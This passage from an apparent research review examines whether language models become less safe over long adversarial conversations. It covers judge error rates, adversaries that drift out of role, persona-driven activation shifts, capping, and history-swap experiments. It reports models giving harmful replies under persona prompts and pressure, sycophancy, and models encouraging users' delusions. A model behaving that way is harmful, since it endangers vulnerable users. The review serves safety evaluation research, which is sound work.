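The fall that remains could mean that the models became more resistant or that the adversary weakened. Owiredu-Ashley had seen the adversary weaken in earlier trial runs of 30 turns. After about 15 turns, it gradually abandoned its goal and began to copy the polite, helpful tone of the model it was supposed to attack. By turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the model for its "thoughtful insights". The adversary's training examples were all single messages, and Owiredu-Ashley thinks the growing amount of cooperative text in the conversation pulled it away from its role.

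For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten rounds and told the adversary never to compliment the model or copy its tone. But in three rounds, all against Gemini, the adversary refused to write an attack, so Gemini's record of resistance includes rounds in which it received no message. The attack messages are not public, so outsiders can't check whether they were as forceful in round 9 as in round 2.

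The judges add more uncertainty. All four failures were clear, with every judge giving a 4 or 5. But across all replies, pairs of judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time, and they disagreed most about whether a reply deserved a 1 or a 2, the range where most of the late settling occurred. The first version of the paper also describes the judges as seeing only the current reply, while the later version describes them as seeing the full conversation, which could change how they score late replies.

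ADVERSA ran one conversation per combination, so it can't separate these explanations. Three of the four failures came in the first round, which shows that a strong opening message can matter more than nine further attempts. The later version lists a separate single-turn test as future work.

### Adversaries that lose their role

An adversary model plays an assigned character, just like the model that plays the vampire Lestat in the long role-playing dialogues. If that model drifts back to its trained defaults, a model playing a hostile user should too. The tested model would then face a more and more agreeable partner and might appear to recover.

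*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents, most of them in simulated business transactions, and found this kind of drift. Agents dropped their assigned roles and mirrored their partners in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the task. This appeared once an agent had taken seven or more turns. Reasoning models did it in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort didn't help. Requiring agents to reply in a structured format cut the rate to 9%. These agents weren't trained as attackers, so ADVERSA's training on single messages can't be the only cause of drift.

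Seven turns is well short of the 51 in Salmani and Lewis's conversations, so their adversary may also have stopped playing its role. If it did, a more persistent adversary might have produced a steeper decline.

Other adversaries get stronger as the conversation goes on. *SaFeR-Steer* attributes the drop in safety over its conversations both to their length and to attacks that adapt and become harder to detect in later turns. The safety curve from such a test reflects both effects, and it would fall even if the conversation's length had no effect.

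Instead of switching to a fixed script, researchers could replace an adaptive adversary partway through with a fresh copy that is shown the earlier turns as someone else's conversation. If the model then starts giving unsafe replies again, the old adversary had probably weakened. If the model keeps refusing attacks that succeed in new conversations, it has become more resistant.

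## The case that judges create the pattern

A model that never changes can appear to drift if the judge makes different mistakes early and late in the conversation. The model seems to get less safe if the judge starts flagging more harmless replies, and seems to recover if the judge then starts missing more harmful ones.

### How changing errors become a trend

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of truly unsafe replies that it labels unsafe. Its *specificity* is the share of truly safe replies that it labels safe. The unsafe rate that a study measures is

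measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the unsafe replies the judge catches, and the second is the safe replies it flags by mistake. The table gives two invented examples in which the model's true unsafe rate stays the same.

| Example | True unsafe rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False decline in safety, early turns | 20% | 90% | 98% | 20% |
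| False decline in safety, late turns | 20% | 90% | 85% | 30% |
| False recovery, early turns | 60% | 90% | 95% | 56% |
| False recovery, late turns | 60% | 70% | 95% | 44% |

A judge could produce a peak followed by a partial fall in measured drift if it more often mistook normal responses for drift in the middle of a conversation and more often missed real drift near the end.

Errors that stay the same throughout the conversation can't do this. The formula can also be written as

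measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

If a judge's sensitivity is always 90% and its specificity is always 85%, the measured change is 0.75 times the true change (0.90 + 0.85 − 1), so a true rise of 40 percentage points looks like a rise of 30. As long as the judge does better than chance, constant errors shrink a trend but don't create one.

A judge's errors can change while its overall accuracy stays constant. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two AI systems that are both unsafe half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system, yet the measured unsafe rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% for the first system, and 90% and 70% for the second. If a judge's errors changed in the same way between turn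 1 and turn 10, the unsafe rate would appear to rise by 14 points even if the true rate stayed at 50%. Researchers therefore need to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Why a judge might make different mistakes later

An early reply usually makes sense on its own, because it either refuses the request or answers it. A later reply might be "Yes, but do the third step first", which nobody can classify without knowing the third step. A judge that receives only the current reply, as in the first version of Owiredu-Ashley's ADVERSA test, may therefore miss more harm as the conversation goes on. A judge that reads the whole dialogue can make the opposite mistake and label a safe reply unsafe because of earlier replies.

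A judge given more context may still not use it well. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing tendencies. A judge could therefore see the whole conversation and still pass a reply that looks harmless and is harmful only because of something the user said at turn 3.

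Harmful content may also be spread over several replies, none of which looks dangerous alone. To recognise it, a judge has to work out what the user is trying to do. *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 2,817 hostile multi-turn conversations and asked them to state the user's underlying goal in one sentence. The models got it right in 47–61% of conversations. On average, they were right in 81% of the conversations written by people but only 24% of those in one automatically generated collection.

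Judges in that test were more accurate on longer transcripts, which counts against the idea that long conversations are always harder to judge. But the collections differed so much in difficulty that a different mix of conversations at each length might explain the result. Many safety tests also tell the judge what the goal is, as Owiredu-Ashley did, which makes judging easier.

A reply's style can change a judge's verdict even when the harmful content stays the same. For *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in different styles. A person who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety test, missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original style and 18 when they were rewritten to read like stories. Two other judges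 also missed more harmful replies in the story style. The fourth, Llama Guard 3, missed one fewer but wrongly flagged 9 of the 50 safe replies, up from 6. Turning the replies into bullet points made little difference.

Some judges also missed more harm when a reply contained a lot of harmless text. If a conversation turns into a story or the replies get longer, the model could therefore appear to recover when it hasn't. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that judge errors may partly explain an earlier finding that attacks appear less successful when models write longer replies.

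#### Harm at the beginning or the end

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) comes closest to testing position directly. It starts with 100 harmless spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 utterances, or roughly two to five turns. Replacing one utterance at a time with an unsafe one, of varying type and severity, produced 24,000 unsafe versions. Each judge then scored the safety of the whole dialogue from 0 to 1, and the unsafe versions should score lower.

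Depending on whether the unsafe utterance came first or last, the size of this drop differed by an average of 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.03 for Qwen2-Audio, both working from transcripts. Yet Llama was better at separating unsafe dialogues from safe ones overall. At the severity level each judge found hardest to detect, Llama's score dropped by 0.46 and Qwen's by 0.23. The judge that does best on a pooled test can therefore be the less consistent one across a conversation.

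The averages of 0.31 and 0.03 ignore direction, so late harm could have been either easier or harder to catch. The judges also scored whole dialogues, and their errors on individual replies could follow a different pattern. But the result shows that position can matter a great deal for one judge and hardly at all for another.

### How accurate safety judges are

Published estimates of judge accuracy range from near chance to more than 90%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels, using replies from four models under five kinds of attack. Average accuracy was 53–57%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

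That figure exaggerates the problem, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to classify. The study is good evidence that judges struggle to tell real harm from false alarms in difficult cases, but it doesn't measure their accuracy over a whole conversation.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results on 400 human-labelled replies that included refusals. The best of six judges, JADES, classified 92.3% of them correctly and flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. The HarmBench classifier, which was also among the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, classified 88.3% correctly. JADES may have had an advantage because its developers also created this set of replies, but it came first on a second set too. In that second set,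 which contained no refusals, more than a third of the replies flagged by the weakest judge were not successful attacks.

Even judges chosen for a major benchmark can make many errors. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tested several combinations of judges for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) and chose the one with the best balance of errors. That combination still passed 16.4% of hazardous replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. MLCommons had deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer hazardous replies. It warns that the errors may vary between attacks and experimental conditions, so they may not cancel out in comparisons.

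A low measured rate can also be misleading. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handled real transactions recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge misses that much, a measured failure rate near zero is no evidence that failures are rare. A flat line at zero over the first few turns could mean either that the model was safe or that the judge missed its early failures.

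#### Changing the judge

Replacing the judge can change the results more than replacing the model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* scored eight kinds of attack on three models in three ways. The average success rate was 68.3% when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, 20.0% with a trained classifier and 26.8% with a language model as judge. The attack that ranked first under the phrase test, at 96.0%, ranked last under the language-model judge, at 2.7%. In many of the replies to this attack that the researchers inspected, the model had translated the request instead of answering it.

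Rewording the judge's instructions can also greatly change how many replies are judged harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of the same instructions and had it judge six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels, so we don't know which version was most accurate.

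These differences can hide a trend, but they don't create one on their own, because a study normally uses the same judge and instructions at every turn. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, had two judges score the same turns. The first scored 52.4% of turns at zero and the second 8.9%. If any score above zero counted as a failure, the failure rate would be 48% under the first judge and 91% under the second. The second rate would have little room to rise, so the stricter judge could hide an increase that the more lenient one would reveal.

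Zhang also found that the effect depends on the subject. The measured rate varied by 39.6 points for requests involving copyright but by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological ones. This gives slightly more reason to trust the measurements for the weapons request in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, although Zhang tested single replies, and Salmani and Lewis used a different judge.

### Why judge errors are unlikely to explain everything

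Some of the reported changes are too large to be plausibly explained by a change in how the judge scores replies. On the weapons request, Llama Guard 4, the only judge Salmani and Lewis used, flagged none of the replies at turn 1 and 56–64% of them at turn 51. If the models had stayed safe, the judge would have gone from flagging no safe replies to flagging more than half of them.

We can estimate the true rate by rearranging the formula:

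true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If Llama Guard 4 had been as inaccurate at turn 51 as the MLCommons benchmark's judges, the true unsafe rates would still be about 40–57%.

The slower decline after turn 6 is less certain. On the weapons request, the safe-response rate fell by another 16–17 points between turns 6 and 51. If a little over half of the replies were truly safe, a drop of about 30 points in the judge's specificity could produce the whole decline. That would be a large change, but smaller changes in specificity and sensitivity together could have the same effect. The erosion view relies mainly on this slow decline, so uncertainty about the judge weakens that view more than it weakens the claim that safety fell.

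Some studies include measurements that don't need a judge, so a judge's errors can't explain those results. Uchibeke counted forbidden payments, Sinha and colleagues checked sums, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted word patterns as well as using a judge.

#### Comparisons with the same judge

Matched comparisons also give a reason to doubt that judges create the pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, collapsed more often with Tang and colleagues' adaptive user than with a scripted one. If the judge's error rates depended only on the turn number, they would be the same in both conditions at any given turn. The measured gap at that turn would then equal the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so it would be zero if the true gap were zero.

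*SaFeR-Steer* similarly compares a model trained on multi-turn attacks with models without that training. The trained model was more likely to get through ten turns without a failure at every threshold tested for an unsafe score. A judge that was simply too strict or too lenient would not explain the gap.

This defence fails if the two conditions produce different kinds of replies. A model playing a vampire writes in a more literary style than the same model without a role, and Eiras and colleagues found that a literary style can make judges miss harm. The judge could then make different errors in the two conditions, even at the same turn. An adaptive user may also get longer or less direct replies than a scripted one.

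#### What human validation covers

Several researchers have checked their judges against people. Tang and colleagues' annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 replies. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, physicians agreed strongly with the judge's "safe" and "unsafe" labels, but less with its "leaky" label. Huang and colleagues, who studied how models use their own earlier replies, found that a human agreed with their judge in 74 of 80 quality comparisons.

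These checks make it unlikely that the judges were guessing, but pooled agreement doesn't show that their errors were constant across turns. Overall agreement of 88% could be 95% in the first half of the conversations and 81% in the second. Tang and colleagues' 100 labelled replies, if spread evenly over 25 turns, would give only four per turn. *SaFeR-Steer* used more labels, with three people rating each of 200 dialogues, but compared them with the judge's ratings by dialogue instead of by turn.

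Agreement between several judges is weaker evidence. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which tests how well models understand long dialogues, found that pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 94.1% of items. But those items weren't about safety, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on some kinds of harmful request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tracked judge accuracy over the steps of several automated attacks and found no consistent rise or fall. This is some evidence that judges don't generally get worse as an attack continues. But most of those steps were attempts to improve a single prompt, so the judges usually weren't assessing a growing conversation.

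### Measuring errors at each turn

To find out whether a judge created a trend, researchers should take equal numbers of replies from early and late turns and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. They can then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each group. The sample must include replies the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because labelling only the flagged ones can't reveal harm the judge missed.

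This can be done with a few hundred labels. With 200 truly safe replies from early turns and 200 from late ones, a fall in specificity from 98% to 85% would be almost five times its standard error. With 50 in each group, it would be only about 2.4 times, and smaller changes would be hard to detect.

Sensitivity is harder to measure early in a conversation because there may be few unsafe replies to label. Researchers could solve this by inserting known unsafe replies at different turns. *RankJudge* (2026) uses a similar design for other kinds of flaw. It places one flaw at a known turn in one of two conversations, and credits the judge only if it identifies the worse conversation, the turn and the type of flaw.

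Researchers could then correct the measured rate at each turn, using human labels from that part of the conversation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the method for a single overall rate. In the false decline from the first table, the measured rate at late turns is 30%. Correcting it with the late specificity of 85% gives the true rate of 20%, but using the early specificity of 98% gives 32%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing error estimates for different models requires the judge to behave the same way on all of them. The same condition applies to reusing them for different turns.

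The correction also becomes unstable when a judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 57%, the correction divides by 0.14, so an error of 2 points in the measured rate becomes an error of about 14 points in the corrected rate. In that case, researchers would do better to replace the judge or use the human labels directly.

Human raters also make mistakes. Ivry and Watanabe's raters recognised 97% of the unsafe dialogues but flagged 15% of the safe ones, so several people should label each reply, with the same instructions and the same amount of earlier conversation that the judge received. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same at early and late turns, its errors did not create the trend. If they differ, the corrected rates will show how much of the trend remains.

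## Does the whole history matter, or mainly the latest message?

Suppose a user sends the same message at turn 2 of one conversation and at turn 40 of another. If the effects of the history build up, the two replies should differ. If the latest message largely determines the reply, they should be much the same. The explanations based on erosion, the transcript and dilution hold only if the history matters. But an adversary who changes the subject or tone over time could produce a falling curve that looks like drift even if the history had no effect.

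Models need the history to understand some requests, such as "do the same for the second one". Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *DailySafe*, measured how much current models use earlier messages in this way. In 60 pairs of everyday conversations, they changed one earlier user message and kept the final request, the images and the model's earlier replies the same. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. When the earlier message made the plan safe instead of unsafe, the share of replies that let the user go ahead rose from 17% to 85% for GPT-6 Sol and from 3% to 73% for Claude Opus 5.5. The shares for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K3 changed by similar amounts.

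Here the history supplies information, so the model is right to change its answer. To show that history causes drift, we would need to see earlier turns change the reply to a message that means the same thing with or without them.

### The Assistant Axis

The main evidence that the latest message mainly matters comes from measurements inside models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual manner from that of other characters. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

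They began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model identified the replies in which the model had really taken on the role. Averaging the activations over all the tokens in those replies gave a vector for the role. Lu and colleagues also had the model answer the questions as itself, which gave a default vector, *d*. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average role:

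*v* = *d* − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ) / *k*

where *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the vectors of the roles that the model fully adopted. To locate any later reply on the axis, they averaged its activations and took the dot product with *v*. A high value means that the model is close to its default manner.

The direction along which the role vectors differ most, found with a standard statistical method, is similar to the axis, which suggests that the axis is not just a product of this subtraction. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. Consultants and reviewers were near one end of the direction found with the statistical method, and ghosts and bards were near the other.

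Lu and colleagues then tracked the models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 playing the user. They ran 100 conversations of each kind and gave the tested models no system prompt. The models stayed near their default manner when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user. These users weren't trying to get forbidden information, so a model can leave its default manner without a hostile user.

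### How well the latest message predicts the model's position

Lu and colleagues investigated what moved the models by turning each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then using those numbers to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that position depends most strongly on the latest message, not on the model's previous position. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept models near the default, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away.

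They also point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. This caveat weakens the conclusion a lot. Suppose a model's position depended only on the *first* message. The latest message would still predict that position well, because a user who began by describing a bereavement is probably still talking about it at turn 12, and one who began with a software bug is probably still talking about code. It would predict changes in position badly, because nothing systematic would be changing. Such a model could therefore produce much the same two results.

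The low figure for changes isn't evidence against the latest message's influence either. A change also depends on the position of the previous reply, and therefore on the previous message, which the prediction leaves out. If the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position, and successive messages are unrelated, it should explain about half as much of the variation in changes, or 33%. When successive messages are similar, the figure is even lower.

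The two regressions that Lu and colleagues describe use only the latest message, so they don't show whether the model carries anything over from turn to turn. A better test would predict each position from both the latest message and the previous position. If including the previous position improved the prediction, the model would be carrying something over.

#### The same question after different openings

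Another experiment in the same paper held the last message fixed. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each opening with the same 440 harmful questions. Models tended to give more harmful replies the further the opening had moved them from their default. The correlation was 0.39–0.52, so a model's position after the opening accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models near the default end very rarely gave harmful replies.

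Since every opening led to the same questions, the differences must come from the earlier turn. Both the character and its distance from the model's default mattered. Angels and demons were about equally far from the default, but models playing demons gave more harmful replies. The history had an effect here, but it did not accumulate, because there was only one earlier turn and the model may simply have kept following the instruction in it.

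A longer example suggests that recent messages can outweigh such an instruction. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it consistently gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it was back in its usual range on the axis and refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs, even though the original instruction was still in the context. But this is only one conversation, and the passport request was new, so Qwen might have refused it earlier too. The change may also have come from the whole series of ordinary questions rather than the latest message.

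### What activation capping shows about cause

A model's position on the axis could be a side effect of harmful behaviour instead of a cause. Lu and colleagues tested this with *activation capping*, which stops the model from moving too far from its default while it generates text. If *h* is the activation vector in a layer and *v* has a length of 1, the method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

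where *τ* is the lowest position allowed. With *τ* at 5, a position of 8 stays as it is, and a position of 3 becomes 5. They set *τ* at roughly the average position of ordinary assistant replies and applied the method to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The test used 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona to elicit harmful answers. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The researchers chose the layers and threshold that did best on these tests, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit.

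Capping changes only the activations, so the drop is good evidence that leaving the default manner helps cause harmful replies, but it isn't the whole cause. Without capping, the persona prompts produced harmful replies 65–89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kind of question without a persona. A 60% reduction still leaves about 26–35%.

Capping also doesn't show whether the history or the latest message moved the model. Lu and colleagues replayed several long conversations with the same user messages and capping on throughout. In one, Qwen had originally encouraged a user's growing belief that they had awakened a conscious AI, and with capping it gave more measured answers. But the capped model also replied differently in the early turns, so by the end it was reading a different history. Capping only the final reply while keeping the original history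 would show how much of the improvement comes from the model's state at that moment.

### Does an unsafe state persist?

If the effect of history builds up through the model's own replies, one unsafe reply should make the next more likely. Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026) report in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* that a model can "lock onto" an unsafe output and repeat it for the rest of a dialogue. They tested three small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Mini and Qwen-4B-Thinking, in 450 conversations of 15 turns. In every conversation, Mistral-7B played the adversary and demanded restricted technical knowledge. Five system prompts gave different accounts of whether humans were monitoring the conversation.

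The visible reply was unsafe in 34–51% of Qwen's turns, 16–32% of DeepSeek's and 6–13% of Phi's, depending on the system prompt. Qwen's written reasoning was safe but its reply was unsafe in up to 13.8% of its turns. Kasu and colleagues link this pattern to locking on, since a model whose reasoning still supports refusing may be following its earlier outputs rather than that reasoning.

Like Salmani and Lewis's averages, though, these percentages can't show whether unsafe behaviour persists, because Kasu and colleagues don't report how often an unsafe reply is followed by another. In one condition, where the system prompt said that humans were watching, they describe Qwen as switching back and forth between safe and unsafe states, which is the opposite of locking on. Some of that switching may be judge error, because the judges read each reply without the conversation around it. The researchers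 have released the labelled conversations, so others can count the transitions.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) counted transitions between refusing and answering in conversations without an adversary. They gave three open-weight models a series of different questions, many of them harmful, ordered so that each resembled the one before. After refusing one question, the models refused the next about 90% of the time. After answering one, they refused the next 30–33% of the time. The gap was 57 percentage points on one set of questions and 59 on the other.

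Much of that gap may come from the similarity of neighbouring questions. A model that refuses one question about stolen credit cards will probably refuse a similar one even without the first in its context. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that neighbours were unrelated, the carry-over weakened. They interpret this as evidence that history has more influence in a coherent conversation, but we'd also expect it to weaken if it came from the similarity of the questions.

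Their better test held the question fixed and compared conversations in which the previous reply had or had not been a refusal. It used only Llama-3.1-8B and questions that the model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, where history can matter most. The gap in refusal rates was about 17 points on one set of questions and 5 on the other. The gap for sycophancy, which here means following the user's stated confidence or doubt instead of the facts, shrank less, from 33 and 14 points in the main test to 20 and 13 with the question fixed. The comparison is rough because the main test averages three models. Still, a previous refusal seems to make another more likely, though by much less than the first figures suggest.

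### Experiments that swap the history

Only a few researchers have measured how safety changes when a long history varies but the final message stays the same. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues used a conversation of about 30,000 tokens between GPT-5 and a researcher playing a man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They gave five models the same test messages with no history, with roughly the first two-fifths of this conversation, and with all of it. Human raters scored the replies.

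GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead intervened more strongly, and often acknowledged earlier mistakes in the transcript as their own before trying to redirect the user. The final messages were the same, so the earlier conversation caused these changes. But the longer histories were also more delusional, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

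*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Its main test gave a model up to 20 messages of history. When the researchers added the preceding 350 messages (roughly 175 turns), the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

A longer history may make replies worse because it contains more bad replies to imitate. Moore and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of length while accounting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on actively helping with harm. The added messages came from the same troubled conversations, so the estimated effect of length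 also includes the effect of whatever else the user and the chatbot had written.

Changing the history doesn't always have a large effect. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) asked chatbots therapy-style questions and measured how strongly certain themes appeared in their stories about themselves. In some sessions the chatbot could read its earlier answers, and in others each question came in a fresh context. The fresh contexts kept 96.4% of the themes. History affected how the stories grew and lasted, more for some models than for others, but a single question was enough to produce most of the pattern. This supports the latest-message view in one of the settings where Lu and colleagues found drift.

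#### Replacing the model's own replies

Li and colleagues replaced models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and measured task performance, but their controls would also be useful in a safety test. In one control, they repeated "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. The average gain on 264 conversations was almost the same with the long version (0.068) as with the short one (0.069), so the gain didn't come from shortening the history. In another, they regenerated the final answer without editing the history, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. On 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing the earlier replies raised scores by about 0.36 more than retrying did.

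The effect of replacing a single reply had almost no relation to that reply's distance from the final message (a correlation of −0.005), so an old reply could do as much damage as a recent one. Replacing all the replies turned 51% of failed tasks into successes, but it also turned 15% of successful tasks into failures.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) applies a similar method to safety. It replaces earlier turns in unsafe conversations with neutral requests, such as asking for a summary, to find the turns on which the failure depends. The dataset labels 1,522 turns across 824 groups of related conversations, or about two per group, and the conversations average about nine turns. This is consistent with a few earlier turns causing most of the harm. But the dataset leaves out cases where the replacement made no difference, so it can't show how often unsafe replies depend on earlier turns.

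### Which findings really conflict

Earlier conversation can change a model's reply to a self-contained message. Experiments by Nicholls and colleagues and by Simhi and colleagues show this, as do the different openings used by Lu and colleagues. In ordinary conversations, though, most of the change in a model's behavior may come from what users ask later on, with the history adding a smaller effect.

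The Assistant Axis measures a model's manner, while Salmani and Lewis's classifier measures harm. These need not change together, because a model can give dangerous instructions in the calm voice of a consultant. Salmani and Lewis's finding that replies got worse while the user's messages began to look milder may therefore be compatible with this weaker version, even though the two seem to conflict.

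The formula that treats concessions as accumulating evidence comes from contexts where every example pointed the same way. Few of the conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated would have been like that. The fifteen automated exchanges that left the agent Paul's persona intact had almost no content, so they are evidence that repetition alone has little effect, but the content of earlier turns could still have a large effect.

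Other results are harder to reconcile. Two of the five models tested by Nicholls and colleagues became safer when given more of a troubling history. Simhi and colleagues found that the most recent reply has the most influence, with smaller effects from the two before it, whereas Li and colleagues found that a turn's distance from the current one hardly mattered. Refusals may depend on recent turns more than task performance does, or the similarity of neighbouring questions in Simhi and colleagues' study may have exaggerated the influence of the most recent reply.

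### An experiment that would decide

The final message should state a harmful request in full, so its meaning doesn't depend on the earlier turns. Researchers would place it after several different histories and compare the safe-response rates. The table shows how each explanation predicts these rates will compare with the rate when the message is sent on its own.

| History before the final message | Only the latest message matters | The user's pressure accumulates | The model's concessions accumulate | Length matters |
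|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile conversation with concessions | No change | Less safe | Less safe | Less safe |
| Same user messages, neutral replies of equal length | No change | Less safe | No change | Less safe |
| Same user messages, refusals of equal length | No change | Less safe | Safer or no change | Less safe |
| Harmless conversation of equal length | No change | No change | No change | Less safe |

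More than one of these effects may be real, and the differences between rows would show how large each is. With 800 replies per row, spread over many conversations, a drop from 60% safe to 50% would be about four times its standard error. Every model should receive the same fixed set of hostile conversations.

Shuffling the earlier turns would also test whether their order matters. If concessions just add up, moving whole turns around should change little. If gradual escalation matters, the shuffled history should do less harm than the original, even though it contains the same words. Johnson and Huo reported that the same questions got acceptable answers in one order and undesirable ones in another, which suggests that order can matter a great deal. But the replies in that test changed along with the order, so a new version should keep each reply with its original message.

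## When unsafe answers peak and then fall, has the model recovered?

Jamil and Schmitt's three-turn medical test shows the clearest peak in the research on pressured conversations. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at turn 1 to 63.0% at turn 2, then fell to 53.1% at turn 3. The models may have given in to the first push and then begun to recover. The third question may also have been easier to refuse, or the user may already have received the information they wanted.

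A fall like this counts as recovery only if the user keeps asking for the same harmful thing, in a form that is no easier to refuse. Every conversation must also continue after its first unsafe reply, the judge must be as accurate after the peak as it was at the peak, and the model must keep refusing. This test comes closer to meeting these conditions than the other tests that reported a peak, but it doesn't meet all of them.

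### The flows behind the averages

In each of 500 scenarios, a user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, and says they will take whatever medicine the model names. In two follow-up messages, the user tries again in other ways, for example by asking what a doctor would give another patient. A language model drafted the scenarios, and two physicians reviewed them all. Eight models were tested on every scenario, for a total of 4,000 conversations. A reply counts as unsafe if it helps the user carry out the plan, for instance by naming the usual drug or a dose, even if it also tells them to see a doctor.

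Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,565 turned unsafe at turn 2 and another 224 had their first unsafe reply at turn 3. The table adds up the published counts for every sequence of labels to show what happened after turn 2. The judge's "leaky" label falls between safe and unsafe.

| Reply at turn 2 | Conversations | Safe at turn 3 | Leaky at turn 3 | Unsafe at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
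| Safe | 1,182 | 916 (77%) | 123 (10%) | 143 (12%) |
| Leaky | 297 | 121 (41%) | 67 (23%) | 109 (37%) |
| Unsafe | 2,521 | 495 (20%) | 156 (6%) | 1,870 (74%) |

At turn 3, 651 conversations stopped being unsafe and 252 became unsafe, a net fall of 399, or 10 percentage points. Of the conversations that were unsafe at the peak, three-quarters stayed unsafe. Only 9% of those that had also been unsafe at turn 1 had a safe reply at turn 3, compared with 26% of those that had started safe.

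The fall also differed greatly between models.

| Model | Unsafe at turn 1 | Unsafe at turn 2 | Unsafe at turn 3 | Unsafe at turn 2, then safe at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 67 of 129 (52%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 40.4% | 21.4% | 106 of 202 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 52.0% | 34.6% | 85 of 260 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 53 of 329 (16%) |
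| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 59 of 361 (16%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.8% | 73.4% | 71.0% | 67 of 367 (18%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 16 of 417 (4%) |
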